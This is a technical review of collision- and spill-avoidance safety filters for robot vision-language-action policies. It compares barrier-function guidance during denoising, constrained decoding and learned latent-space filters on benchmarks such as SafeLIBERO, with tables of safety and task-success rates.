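The problem has 10 constraints and 30 variables (three velocity components for each of ten actions). The distance is not linear in the positions, so the problem isn't a QP, but a general-purpose solver still takes less than a millisecond. Even ten solves add less than 10 ms to a policy call. The problem contains no speed limits, so a corrected action could require the arm to move faster than it can.

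### How the correction spreads over the chunk

Suppose each of the four actions in a chunk moves the gripper 1 cm straight towards an obstacle, and B starts at 3 cm. Without correction, B would end at −1 cm. The table shows the corrected movements in centimetres.

| Correction | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 | Final B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action at a time, γ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
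| Whole chunk, γ = 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Whole chunk, γ = 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| Whole chunk, γ = 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Whole chunk, γ = 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 1.23 |

Most of the spreading comes from solving for all the actions together, which the joint filter in *LIBERO-Safety* also does. Lowering γ slows the early actions further and leaves more room at the end. English and colleagues used γ = 0.9, which is close to requiring only that every predicted position be safe.

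The correction in this example only slows the gripper. Any sideways movement around the obstacle would have to come from the network's response.

### Whether the network keeps the correction

The network's response depends on Â, the estimate of the finished chunk that real-time chunking also uses. The last denoising step sets the chunk exactly to Â, so an earlier correction affects the final chunk only if it has changed Â.

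If the policy can take two routes, an early correction can push the partial chunk from one to the other, and Â changes with it. But if the policy's chunks all lie close to one path, Â hardly depends on the partial chunk, and the network keeps pulling the motion back toward that path. The evidence that a VLA's chunks tend to cluster suggests this may be common. Most of the lasting change to the motion would then come from the correction after the last denoising step, and the method would amount to joint filtering of a finished chunk.

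English and colleagues do not report an ablation that corrects only the finished chunk and keeps everything else the same. That comparison would show how much the intermediate corrections contribute.

### Results on SafeLIBERO

The comparison with AEGIS gave these rates:

| Suite | Collision avoidance, AEGIS | Collision avoidance, guided | Task success, AEGIS | Task success, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
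| Spatial | 75.5% | 76.5% | 73.3% | 76.8% |
| Goal | 81.5% | 88.3% | 75.3% | 87.3% |
| Object | 74.8% | 84.0% | 80.3% | 85.8% |
| Long | 79.6% | 82.5% | 43.8% | 76.8% |
| All | 77.9% | 82.8% | 68.1% | 81.6% |

The largest gain is in task success on the Long suite. English and colleagues attribute it to the network's ability to adapt. In a task with several stages, the arm passes the obstacle repeatedly, and corrections made after generation push the policy further from familiar states each time.

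However, the comparison is uneven because the guided method reads obstacle positions from the simulator, while AEGIS has to find the obstacle in camera images. The 77.9% matches the rate Hu and colleagues published for the first version of AEGIS, perception errors included.

The guided policy also seems to have had more time. It averaged 484 steps on one Object task and 581 on one Long task, above SafeLIBERO's limits of 300 and 550, unless the steps were counted differently. The unguided policy averaged exactly 300 steps, the limit, on an Object task it never completed. English and colleagues say the delays come mainly from the policy issuing neutral actions when its images are uninformative. Extra time could turn some failures into successes, but it doesn't explain every gain. On one Goal task, the guided policy succeeded in every episode and took 105 steps on average, while AEGIS succeeded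 in 80% and took 165.

They also don't report the safe success rate. From the two overall rates, it must lie between 64% and 82% for the guided policy and between 46% and 68% for AEGIS. A fairer baseline is the imitation of AEGIS in *Your Model Already Knows*, which also took its obstacle information from the simulator and averaged a 59% safe success rate over the same suites and levels. The guided policy's rate is still at least 5 points higher, though the two were evaluated separately and the question of time limits remains.

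### What is still guaranteed

The algorithm checks the chunk after every denoising step, including the last, so the finished chunk satisfies the barrier condition at all ten predicted positions if the solver finds a solution. The final correction secures safety, but it is also the most like an ordinary filter because the network cannot adapt to it.

The early checks are much less meaningful. Suppose a command of 1 moves the gripper 1 cm per step and the noise is in the same units. If the finished chunk will move the gripper 10 cm forward, the partial chunk after one denoising step shows about 1 cm of it, plus a random error, typically 2.8 cm in each direction. Halfway through denoising, it shows 5 cm, with a typical error of 1.6 cm. An early check can miss a real collision 8 cm ahead, or correct for one that appears only because of the noise. Predicting the positions from Â would probably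 work better.

The distance formula can also overestimate the gap. It measures from the obstacle's centre to the ellipsoid along the line between the two centres, but another point on the ellipsoid may be closer. For an ellipse with half-widths of 6 and 12 cm, and an obstacle centred 12 cm from the ellipse's centre along each axis, the formula gives 9.4 cm, while the true distance is 8.5 cm. This error uses up most of the 1 cm margin. AEGIS's separating plane errs on the safe side instead. On one Object task, the guided policy avoided collisions in 46% of episodes, against 78% for AEGIS. English and colleagues suggest that the ellipsoid approximation may have left too little clearance.

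The barrier covers only the gripper's position, so the ellipsoid doesn't turn with the gripper and the rest of the arm is unprotected. On one Spatial task, where the obstacle forces the arm into an unusual pose, the guided policy succeeded in 70% of episodes and AEGIS in 88%.

Like any filter that runs once per chunk, the method can't respond to an obstacle that moves before the next policy call, which can be half a second away. *Safe Streaming Flow Planning by Aligning Sampling Dynamics with Execution Dynamics* (Jang, Ancha et al., 2026) avoids this problem with a planner that generates one state at a time as the robot moves. It filters only the command about to be executed, using the robot's current state. This planner must be specially trained, but with an existing VLA, a designer could guide the chunk during generation and still run a per-action filter on updated obstacle positions.

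### Intervening later, or more gently

*SafeFlowMatcher* (Yang, Jang and Han, 2025) argues against constraining the early, noisy paths, because the robot never executes them. Its planner generates a rough path without constraints, usually in a single step, and then corrects it over several more steps while the network's influence fades out.

In a simulated maze, this produced complete paths in all 100 trials. Three versions that applied the barrier from pure noise onwards left broken paths in 12%, 41% and 100% of trials. Some waypoints got stuck at the edge of an obstacle while their neighbours ended up elsewhere, leaving a jump that no robot could follow. On a block-stacking task, the difference was small (a score of 0.76 against 0.73).

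The maze planner corrects each waypoint separately, while English and colleagues' method adds up displacements and corrects them together, which should make such jumps less likely. The result still suggests that a method can skip the early corrections without losing much.

Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*, keep the constraint throughout but loosen it at the start:

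h̃ = h(A) + ε

The allowance ε starts large enough to admit the initial noise and shrinks to zero by the last step. If h̃ stays nonnegative at every step, the finished sample satisfies h ≥ 0. The proof uses the exact condition, but the implementation solves a linear approximation whose accumulated error has no proven bound.

Gadginmath and colleagues argue for intervening early using a bound on how far the corrections shift the model's output distribution. The bound divides the squared size of each correction by the square of the noise added at that step, so a correction of a given size adds less to the bound when the noise is large. This applies to diffusion models that add fresh noise at every step. Flow matching adds none, and they acknowledge that the bound then no longer applies. It therefore doesn't establish that early corrections shift the output distribution less in π0.5, which uses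 flow matching.

They tested the method on a diffusion policy that pushes a T-shaped block, with a limit on how abruptly the motion could change direction or speed. Violations fell from 14 per episode to none, the average reward stayed at 0.92, and generation time rose from 47 to 63 ms. The experiment didn't test collision avoidance, which they say would need a model of how actions change the robot's state. English and colleagues' method uses a simple model of that kind, a sum of velocities.

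### One barrier for the whole chunk

*Safe Vision Language Action Models via Barrier Enhanced Flow Matching*, an anonymous project page, describes a variant that combines the safety values of all the actions in a chunk into one smooth function. The usual form of such a function is

h = −(1/κ)·ln(e^(−κh₁) + … + e^(−κh_n))

where h_i is the safety value for action i. The result is never larger than the smallest h_i, so keeping h positive keeps them all positive. It can be smaller by as much as ln(n)/κ. With ten actions that all keep 3 cm of clearance, h is 1.8 cm if κ is 2 per centimetre and 2.8 cm if κ is 10. A small κ gives a smoother function but forbids more free space.

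The variant also limits joint speeds and penalises abrupt changes between actions, both of which are missing from English and colleagues' program. The page reports more than 150 trials on a small SO-101 arm:

| Method | Safety rate | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| π0 without a filter | 15.0% | 75.0% |
| CBF filter on the model's output | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| Barrier during denoising | 100.0% | 77.4% |

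It demonstrates two barriers, a plane that keeps the gripper off the table and a spherical no-go region. A filter should rarely fail with shapes this simple, so the 68.2% may reflect a weak baseline or poor tracking by the arm. The page doesn't include the number of trials for each method.

The page also states a guarantee of forward invariance over denoising time, meaning that once the partial chunk is safe, later denoising steps keep it safe. The guarantee does not cover an obstacle that moves during execution. The page refers to a paper for the proof, but the paper does not appear to be public.

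Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *ActSafeGuard* that a network trained without constraints has not learned to work with them. Their method shortens any denoising step that would leave the permitted region, during both training and use. With fixed position limits, it raised the average success rate of π0.5 from 75.25% to 80.25%, while projecting actions onto the permitted region gave 74.75%. But the region must be convex, meaning that a straight line between any two permitted points stays inside it. The space around an obstacle is not convex, so the method suits joint and workspace limits better than collision avoidance.

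### Policies that choose tokens

To guide generation, the designer must be able to read and change the partial chunk between denoising steps and know how to convert its numbers into metres. A remote service that returns only finished chunks doesn't give this access, whereas AEGIS needs only the output.

Some VLAs have no denoising loop, so there is no partial chunk to adjust. OpenVLA, for example, generates an action as a series of tokens, choosing each from a fixed list, and it doesn't revise a token once chosen. The safety mechanism must therefore change the token probabilities before each choice, a method called constrained decoding.

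*SafeDec* (Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, 2025) corrects actions during generation for robots that navigate simulated homes. A simple motion model predicts where each available action would take the robot, and the decoder sets the probability of every rule-breaking action to zero. If the policy gives "forward" a probability of 0.6, "left" 0.3 and "turn in place" 0.1, and moving forward is forbidden, the other two become 0.75 and 0.25. A filter that always substitutes a safe default, in this case turning in place, would choose that action every time.

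Constrained decoding and the filter both obeyed the rules in every episode. Across nine combinations of policy and rule, constrained decoding completed 0.5 to 5 percentage points more tasks than the filter, but 1 to 10 points fewer than the unconstrained policy. A softer version of constrained decoding raises the probability of safer actions without banning the others. It completed more tasks than the strict version in every combination, but obeyed the rules in only 83 to 96% of episodes.

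Kapoor and colleagues tested constrained decoding only on navigation, where each token is a complete movement. It is harder with a robot arm. OpenVLA uses a separate token for each number in an action, and the safety of a sideways movement depends on the forward and vertical movements that accompany it. When the decoder chooses the first token, the others haven't been generated, so it would have to check whether that choice still allows a safe combination.

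An action that passes the check can still leave the robot unable to complete its task safely, for example with its gripper stalled in front of a carton. Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, derive a rule that accounts for this. In its simplest form, the rule multiplies the policy's probability for an action by the chance that the same policy will then complete the task safely. If two actions have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and their chances of safe completion are 0.1 and 0.8, the less likely action scores higher, at 0.24 compared with 0.07.

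Calculating that chance exactly is impractical while the robot is running, so the practical version uses an approximate score and reconsiders the policy's choice only when a warning signal triggers. In six simulated household settings, it reduced the average safety cost by 1.9 to 57.5% and kept task success within 2.5 percentage points of the original policy's. It can still miss a dead end if the warning signal doesn't trigger.

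## Learned filters for hazards without a geometric formula

Most of the filters described so far measure danger as a distance to an obstacle. Such a distance can't measure the risk of a spill when a robot lifts an open bag of candy by its closed end. Whether the candy spills depends on how it lies in the bag, how the bag folds and how fast the arm moves, and the cameras can't see most of this. But a person can easily label a picture by whether candy has already spilled. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a filter that learns from such labels.

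### From labelled images to a safety value

The filter relies on a world model. This network compresses the camera images and the arm's state into a set of numbers z, the latent state, and predicts the next latent state for any action. A classifier ℓ(z) is then trained to give positive values for images labelled safe and negative values for images that show a spill. For the candy bag, the training data were 1,300 recorded trajectories: 1,000 of random motion, 150 careful lifts and 150 spills.

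The classifier recognises a spill only once it has happened. To intervene earlier, the filter uses the reachability value from the first section, computed on latent states:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max_a V(z′) }

where z′ is the latent state that the world model predicts after action a. V is negative if the robot will fail whatever it does.

Suppose ℓ is 1 before a spill and −1 after it. If the candy is already sliding out and every action leads to a spill, V = min{1, −1} = −1, although ℓ is still 1. One step earlier, lowering the bag would have prevented the spill, so V = min{1, max(1, −1)} = 1, and only lifting the bag further leads to a state where V = −1.

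The latent state in the candy test has nearly 100,000 numbers, too many for an exact solution. A neural network therefore learns an approximate V by reinforcement learning inside the world model, so training causes no more real spills. The same training produces a backup policy that chooses the action with the highest value. In a simulated test, a robot had to lift a block from between two others. The value function flagged the danger at step 14, when the neighbouring blocks began to tip, but the classifier did not flag it until step 28, when they had fallen.

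While the robot runs, the filter predicts the result z′ of each proposed action. If V(z′) is above a small threshold ε, the robot executes the action. Otherwise it executes the backup action.

Nakamura and colleagues tested this at 15 Hz with a diffusion policy that had learned to lift the bag by its closed end, from demonstrations with the opening sealed. The filter cut the number of runs with a spill by 63.6%. About a quarter of the 15 filtered runs still spilled something, but all but one of these lost less than 5% of the candy, whereas the unfiltered policy often lost about 85%.

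### Switching to a backup or correcting smoothly

Switching discards the whole proposed action, including the harmless parts. The backup policy also has no information about the task. If the task policy keeps trying to lift the bag and the backup keeps holding it down, the candy is safe but the robot stalls.

A smooth filter looks for the acceptable action closest to the proposed one, as the QP in a geometric filter does. LatentCBF, which Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) presented in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, does this with a learned value. An action a is acceptable if

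Q(z, a) − ε ≥ (1 − γ)·(V(z) − ε)

Here Q(z, a) estimates the safety value if the robot takes action a and then follows the backup policy. With γ = 0.15, one of the settings used on the real robot, a single step may use at most 15% of the remaining margin.

Q is a neural network that is not linear in the action, so the problem is no longer a QP. LatentCBF scores 7,600 candidate actions, nearly half of them blends of the policy's action and the backup action. It executes the acceptable candidate closest to the policy's action, or the backup action if none is acceptable. This takes about 10 ms, apparently not counting the time to encode the images. Predicting each candidate's outcome with the world model took 115 ms for only 30 candidates, and the graphics card ran out of memory at 50.

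### Why a classifier makes a poor barrier

The classifier's training depends only on whether an image shows a failure, not on how close the robot is to one. Its output therefore stays near its maximum until just before the failure and then drops suddenly, and the value function inherits this shape. The following made-up numbers show the effect on the barrier condition, with γ = 0.1 and ε = 0:

| Value function | Value now | Minimum allowed next | After a slow lift | After a fast lift |
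|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a classifier | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| From a smooth margin | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.40 |

With the classifier, the filter can't distinguish the fast lift from the slow one until the last moment, so it passes both and then has to make a large correction. With the smooth margin, it rejects the fast lift early and allows the slow one.

Nakamura and colleagues support this with a theorem that bounds the steepness of the value function by a multiple of the steepness of the margin. The bound implies that a gentle margin gives a gentle value function, but not that a steep margin gives a steep one. The theorem requires the distance between nearby states to grow by less than about 0.5% in one step, given the discount factor they used. Contact with objects can easily violate this, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions may not hold in a latent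 space.

LatentCBF makes the margin smoother with a gradient penalty. During training, it picks random points on the straight line between a safe latent state and a failed one, and penalises the margin function if its slope there differs from a small target value. The function then rises gradually from failure to safety, and people don't have to label how dangerous each image is. In a simulated driving task, the penalty reduced the largest one-step change in the margin from 1.2 to 0.17, with similar classification accuracy. With the penalty, smooth correction changed the policy's actions 45% less than switching did, compared with 13% less without it.

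LatentCBF's second change is to take half of the imagined trajectories used to train Q from the task policy. A backup policy that protects the candy may never grasp the bag, so a network trained only on that policy's actions gives poor estimates for the actions a task policy proposes. Without this mixture, the robot moved erratically in a lifting test and spilled candy in 20% of trials. However, the filter is then partly fitted to one task policy, and a new policy may require new training.

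### Spills, stalls and successful lifts

The main hardware test used a diffusion policy trained on both safe and unsafe grasps. The policy started from three positions: one where it always spilled, one where it never did, and one where it could do either. Each filter had 20 trials per position.

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching, with gradient penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
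| Smooth correction, no gradient penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

With the switching filter, the robot stalled instead of spilling and completed no more lifts than it did with the unfiltered policy. The switching filter and LatentCBF used the same value function, so their results differed because of how they corrected actions. But smooth correction without the penalty did no better than switching, so the improvement required both smooth correction and the penalty.

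LatentCBF raised the rate of safe lifts from 0 to 100% at the position where the policy always spilled. At the mixed position, only 40% of trials ended in safe lifts, and the other 60% stalled. Nakamura and colleagues attribute the stalls to corrections that took the arm into states the policy hadn't been trained on. Zero spills in 60 trials is a good result, but it is statistically compatible with a true spill rate of up to about 5%.

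### Choosing the constraint with an instruction

A filter trained to prevent candy spills doesn't protect a wine bottle. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (August 2026) trains one filter for several constraints and selects among them with a sentence such as "avoid the milk box". The vision-language part of π0.5 processes the sentence along with two camera images and the arm's state. The filter averages the resulting 968 tokens into one vector and uses it to compute the safety value and the backup action. The same scene can therefore have a high safety value under one instruction and a low one under another.

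The researchers tested it in simulation with hand-written controllers that ignored the constraint. In one task the robot moved a block, and in the other it wiped dirt off a table. Each task had one or two forbidden objects. For wiping, they measured success as the share of dirt removed.

| Task | Filter input | Collisions | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block | No filter | 76% | 100% |
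| Moving a block | Camera images | 46% | 40% |
| Moving a block | Exact positions | 46% | 60% |
| Wiping | No filter | 84% | 62% |
| Wiping | Camera images | 72% | 6% |
| Wiping | Exact positions | 48% | 9% |

These results are weak for a safety filter. Collisions remained common even with exact positions, so poor perception is only part of the problem. In recordings of failed episodes, the arm often jittered in front of an obstacle or moved away from one forbidden object and hit another.

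The instruction does influence the filter, though. In block-moving episodes where the controller drove the arm at an object, the arm touched the object 74% of the time if the instruction didn't mention it and 26% of the time if it did. With objects absent from the filter's training, these figures were 60% and 52%, so mentioning the object made little difference. The filter did better in a stacking task, where the instruction named the next block to grasp. The controller always reached for the wrong block first, but with the filter the robot grasped only correct blocks in 80% of three-block episodes, and in 82% when two of the colours were new.

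The collision tasks don't really need a learned filter, because both can be defined by distance, which the simulator supplied during training. For spills, a person or a model has to label the failures. Of eleven vision-language models tested as labellers, the most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised only 56% of failures.

### Timing of the language-conditioned filter

On a data-centre graphics card, encoding the images and the instruction takes about 42 ms of the 50 ms available per step. The value and backup-action networks take less than 0.5 ms each, so switching takes about 43 ms in total. A π0.5 policy could not simply share its encoding with the filter, because the filter's input includes the constraint and the filter needs a new image at every step, not once per chunk.

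Sampling 200 candidates and choosing the safe one closest to the proposed action takes about 220 ms, more than four times the budget. The results above all used sampling, with the simulator paused while the filter ran. On a real robot, only switching would be fast enough. Switching did about as well as sampling in the two collision tasks, but completed 33% of three-block stacks compared with 52% for sampling.

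The delay may be avoidable, since LatentCBF scores 7,600 candidates in 10 ms by processing them in parallel. Here, half of the 200 candidates come from the backup policy. Running the backup policy's network separately for each of those 100 candidates, and the value network separately for all 200, would take about 130 ms, which would account for most of the extra time.

### Detecting danger and choosing a safe action

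Sampling helps only if the value function can tell which candidate is safer. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (November 2026), the source of the earlier resampling results, tests this by first removing prediction error, using an exact copy of the simulator as the world model. Bolla's filter checks the policy's first chunk for the violations described earlier and for contact forces above 200 newtons. If it finds one, it simulates 15 more chunks and picks the one with the fewest violations. If all 16 are unsafe, it also tries two short fallback motions: a 2 cm lift, and the same lift combined with a small move away from the nearest unrelated object.

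Each filtered episode had an unfiltered counterpart with the same task, layout and sampling noise. Changes are in percentage points, and the fourth column counts the pairs in which only one of the two episodes was safe.

| Policy and benchmark | Pairs | Safety | Made safe / unsafe | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-Spatial | 400 | +11.5 | 46 / 0 | within 3 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | 200 | +23.5 | 50 / 3 | −5.0 |
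| π0-FAST, LIBERO-Spatial | 500 | +12.6 | 64 / 1 | within 3 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 500 | +23.0 | 122 / 7 | within 3 |
| SmolVLA, LIBERO-Spatial | 500 | +14.8 | 74 / 0 | within 3 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Plus-Spatial | 210 | +15.7 | 33 / 0 | −2.8 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Plus-10 | 210 | +25.7 | 55 / 1 | −2.9 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa (3 tasks) | 107 | +30.8 | 33 / 0 | +2.8 |

Safety rose in all eight comparisons. The largest gain is the least reliable, because 24 of the 33 rescued episodes came from one RoboCasa task that π0.5 rarely completed anyway. On LIBERO-10, π0.5's success rate fell from 88% to 83%, but the share of episodes that were both safe and successful rose from 62% to 81.5%.

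Bolla then replaced the simulator with learned critics that predict whether a chunk will cause a violation. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe chunk gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one, where 0.5 is chance. Across all situations, the critics given the chunk scored between 0.778 and 0.864. A critic given only the current state also scored 0.864.

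A critic can have a high AUROC without helping the robot choose between action chunks. Suppose 12 of 16 chunks are unsafe when the gripper is in a cramped corner, and 1 of 16 is unsafe in open space. A critic that gives every chunk in the corner the same high risk and every chunk in the open the same low risk has an AUROC of 0.86 over the 32 chunks, but it can't rank the chunks within either place. Within a single situation, the critics that took the chunk as input had an AUROC of only 0.551 to 0.560.

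The training data may be partly responsible. Only 1,641 of 46,202 training decisions had both safe and unsafe chunks to compare. A latent world model similar to the one in the candy tests also ranked chunks no better than chance. LatentCBF's success is consistent with this because its candidates span the full range of blends between the policy's action and the backup action, whereas chunks sampled from one policy are often nearly alike.

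Choosing a safe alternative also requires more accurate object positions than detecting an unsafe chunk does. When Bolla shifted the objects in the simulator's copy by a median of 2.35 mm, the AUROC for detecting an unsafe first chunk was still 0.95. But in situations with a safe alternative, the filter found one only 61% of the time, compared with 100% when the positions were exact. In full episodes with π0.5, a median error of 3.18 mm removed 70% of the safety gain on LIBERO-Spatial and 34% on LIBERO-10. Part of that loss came from the 5 mm limit on pushing unrelated objects. A shifted object can appear to have passed the limit already, and the filter then misses any further push.

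The median error can also be misleading. A network that read positions from images had a median error of 0.56 mm on unrelated objects, but one reading in ten was off by at least 3.4 mm. Its errors were larger on the objects the robot was handling. The safety gain with this network was 6.5 points smaller than with normally distributed errors of about the same median.

A robot may not need to rank the policy's chunks. For π0.5, a version that tried only the two fallback motions whenever the first chunk looked unsafe came within 0.8 points of the full filter's safety rate on LIBERO-Spatial and 3.5 points on LIBERO-10. It lowered task success on LIBERO-10 by 7 points, compared with 5 for the full filter. This version still used the exact simulator to compare the fallbacks with the original chunk, so these results don't show that a learned detector would do as well.

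None of this runs in real time. The robot executes the five actions between decisions in 0.25 seconds, but checking a safe chunk took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds and handling an unsafe one took 5 to 8 seconds.

### What assurance a learned filter can give

A learned filter can have a measured failure rate or a statistical bound, but not a proof that the real robot will stay safe. Nakamura and colleagues note that even a perfectly computed value function would assure safety only with respect to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. An error in the world model also makes the value wrong. In one of their tests, a model trained without examples of a car turning right classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a collision. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes the more dangerous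 error, in which the world model predicted, in an unfamiliar situation, that the robot would jump from a failure region to a safe state, so the filter did not detect the danger.

One approach treats latent states as unsafe when an ensemble of models disagrees about them. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) instead compares each prediction with the next observation. Its filter considers a wider range of latent states when recent errors are larger, and uses the lowest safety value in that range. This makes the filter more cautious after bad predictions, but it can't guard against the first one.

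Conformal calibration bounds the probability that a learned filter accepts an unsafe action. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, apply it to a simulated ball in a maze. They compute risk scores for a set of unsafe actions that the filter has not seen in training, then set the threshold low enough to catch nearly all of them. With 598 such actions and a target of 2%, the threshold is the 11th-lowest score. The filter then accepts a new unsafe action with a probability of at most 2%. This bound holds however poor the classifier is, but a poor classifier refuses more safe actions.

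The bound applies to a single unsafe action, not to a whole episode. If the policy proposed 35 unsafe actions and the filter's errors were independent, the chance that it accepts at least one could reach about 51%. Keeping the system safe also requires a backup that always works. Braking always worked for the ball, but stopping the arm may not prevent a spill if candy is already sliding out of a bag.

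A filter can also meet an average bound while handling one hazard badly. The maze contained a block that was visible to the camera, but the world model's latent state didn't retain it. The filter built on that latent state accepted 1.8% of all unsafe actions, as intended, but 15.3% of those made unsafe by the block. It also refused 30% of safe actions. A separate image encoder trained only on safety labels reduced the acceptance rate for unsafe actions involving the block to 2.9% and the refusal rate for safe actions to 16%.

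The bound holds only if new unsafe actions come from the same distribution as the calibration set. Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random actions and left planner actions to future work. For a VLA, the calibration set would have to contain unsafe actions that the policy itself proposes in the scenes where it will work, and a new policy or different objects would require recalibration.

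## How much task success filtering costs

When there are obstacles on the table, a filter can raise a policy's task success and still leave it far below what the same policy achieves without obstacles. Most papers only compare success with and without the filter when obstacles are present.

### With and without obstacles

Hugging Face's *LIBERO* documentation page gives π0.5's success rates on the original benchmark, which has no added obstacles. In Physical Intelligence's own evaluation, the policy completed 98.8% of episodes in the Spatial suite, 98.2% in Object, 98.0% in Goal and 92.4% in Long, an average of 96.9%. Hugging Face's reproduction averaged 97.5%.

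On SafeLIBERO, Hu and colleagues measured a task success rate of 57.8% without a filter and 67.5% with AEGIS. AEGIS gains about 10 points over the unfiltered policy, which keeps hitting obstacles, but its success rate is still 29 points below the obstacle-free score.

Some of that shortfall has causes other than the filter. SafeLIBERO uses only 16 of the 40 LIBERO tasks, and these may be harder than the rest. The obstacle also forces a longer path, and an unfamiliar object in the image can disturb the policy even if the arm never goes near it. This last effect may be small. In *LIBERO-Safety*, unseen objects lowered the success rate of π0.5 only from 58.0% to 56.7%, although that policy had trained on heavily randomised scenes.

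It would help to know how many of the SafeLIBERO episodes any robot could complete safely. *LIBERO-Safety* provides such a reference point for its own tasks. In a test with objects held in human hands, a motion planner with exact knowledge of the scene completed 87% of episodes without a collision, while π0.5 completed 51.3%.

### AEGIS with and without rotation

The revised AEGIS paper covers one setting where the policy can only translate the gripper and another where the policy can both translate and rotate it. Each cell shows the rate without the filter and then with it, over 400 episodes per suite.

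| Suite | Avoidance, translation only | Success, translation only | Avoidance, full actions | Success, full actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 15.3 → 75.5% | 59.8 → 73.3% | 14.0 → 68.0% | 59.3 → 68.5% |
| Goal | 23.8 → 81.5% | 54.3 → 75.3% | 20.0 → 76.5% | 60.0 → 82.8% |
| Object | 23.0 → 74.8% | 53.8 → 80.3% | 18.0 → 71.3% | 57.5 → 72.5% |
| Long | 12.8 → 79.6% | 35.8 → 43.8% | 16.5 → 59.8% | 54.3 → 46.3% |
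| All | 18.7 → 77.9% | 50.9 → 68.1% | 17.1 → 68.9% | 57.8 → 67.5% |

In the Long suite, AEGIS raised task success by 8 points with translation only and lowered it by 8 points with full actions. Success with AEGIS was similar in the two settings (43.8% and 46.3%), but removing rotation lowered the unfiltered policy's success by 18.5 points. The full-action result is therefore the better guide to how much the filter reduces task success, because the translation-only gain is measured against a weakened policy.

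During long tasks, AEGIS has more chances to push the gripper into unfamiliar positions, such as the unusual heights that Hu and colleagues observed. If the policy had a 90% chance of continuing normally after each correction, one correction would make 10% of runs fail, and four would make 34% fail.

The paper also reports unfiltered results for OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA. It gives the average avoidance rate with full actions as 5.7%, but the rates for the four suites (8.3%, 19.5%, 11.5% and 6.0%) average 11.3%. This discrepancy doesn't affect the results for AEGIS, which filtered only π0.5.

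The average gain combines very different results from individual scenarios. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* breaks down the translation-only results by task and level. Outside the Long suite, the change in success with AEGIS ranged from −14 to +86 points. Two Level I scenarios in the Object suite account for 29% of AEGIS's gain across the benchmark. The unfiltered policy had a collision in every episode of both scenarios. AEGIS raised success from 6% to 92% in one and from 0% to 74% in the other.

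On one Goal task, the unfiltered policy collided in 88% of Level I episodes but still completed the task in 88% of episodes, so preventing collisions could do little to raise success. AEGIS raised it to 92%.

### A second evaluation, with a wider filter

Wilkinson and colleagues reran AEGIS alongside VLPSA, their filter for the whole arm and the held object. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals over 1,600 episodes per method.

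| Rate | No filter | AEGIS | VLPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 49.1 ± 2.4% | 68.1 ± 2.3% | 55.5 ± 2.4% |
| Collision avoidance | 23.1 ± 2.1% | 73.0 ± 2.2% | 91.2 ± 1.4% |
| Safe success | 18.3 ± 1.9% | 54.4 ± 2.4% | 52.1 ± 2.4% |

They changed the protocol in four ways. AEGIS received the obstacle's true identity instead of using a vision-language model to identify it. All controllers ran at 100 Hz instead of 20 Hz. They also changed the success criteria slightly, to match what a person would call a finished task, and used a new test for what counted as a collision.

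The confidence intervals cover only chance variation within this protocol. Unfiltered π0.5 scored 8.7 points lower than in Hu and colleagues' evaluation, a far larger difference than the interval allows for. AEGIS scored almost the same in both evaluations, so its apparent benefit rose from 10 points to 19 mainly because the baseline was lower. The intervals are also a poor guide to new tasks, because the effect varies so much between scenarios.

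AEGIS's task success rate was 12.6 percentage points higher than VLPSA's. The robot completed the task despite a collision in 13.7% of episodes with AEGIS and 3.4% with VLPSA (task success minus safe success). This difference accounts for 10.3 of the 12.6 points, so most of AEGIS's lead comes from episodes with collisions.

### Collisions turn into safe failures

Zhen and colleagues ran a third evaluation, in which every method started from identical layouts. Their filter, WBAG, also protects the whole arm and the held object. The published rates of both studies are enough to divide all episodes into four outcomes:

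| Study and method | Success, no collision | Success, collision | Failure, collision | Failure, no collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilkinson and colleagues, no filter | 18.3% | 30.8% | 46.1% | 4.8% |
| AEGIS | 54.4% | 13.7% | 13.3% | 18.6% |
| VLPSA | 52.1% | 3.4% | 5.4% | 39.1% |
| Zhen and colleagues, no filter | 19.0% | 39.6% | 39.2% | 2.3% |
| AEGIS | 51.1% | 11.3% | 17.9% | 19.8% |
| WBAG | 59.4% | 0.7% | 1.9% | 38.0% |

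The two studies agree closely. Without a filter, the robot rarely fails unless it also hits something. With AEGIS, about a fifth of episodes end in failure with no collision, and with either of the wider filters almost two-fifths do. The failures caused by filtering are among these collision-free failures (last column), although many of these episodes would also have failed without a filter, after a collision.

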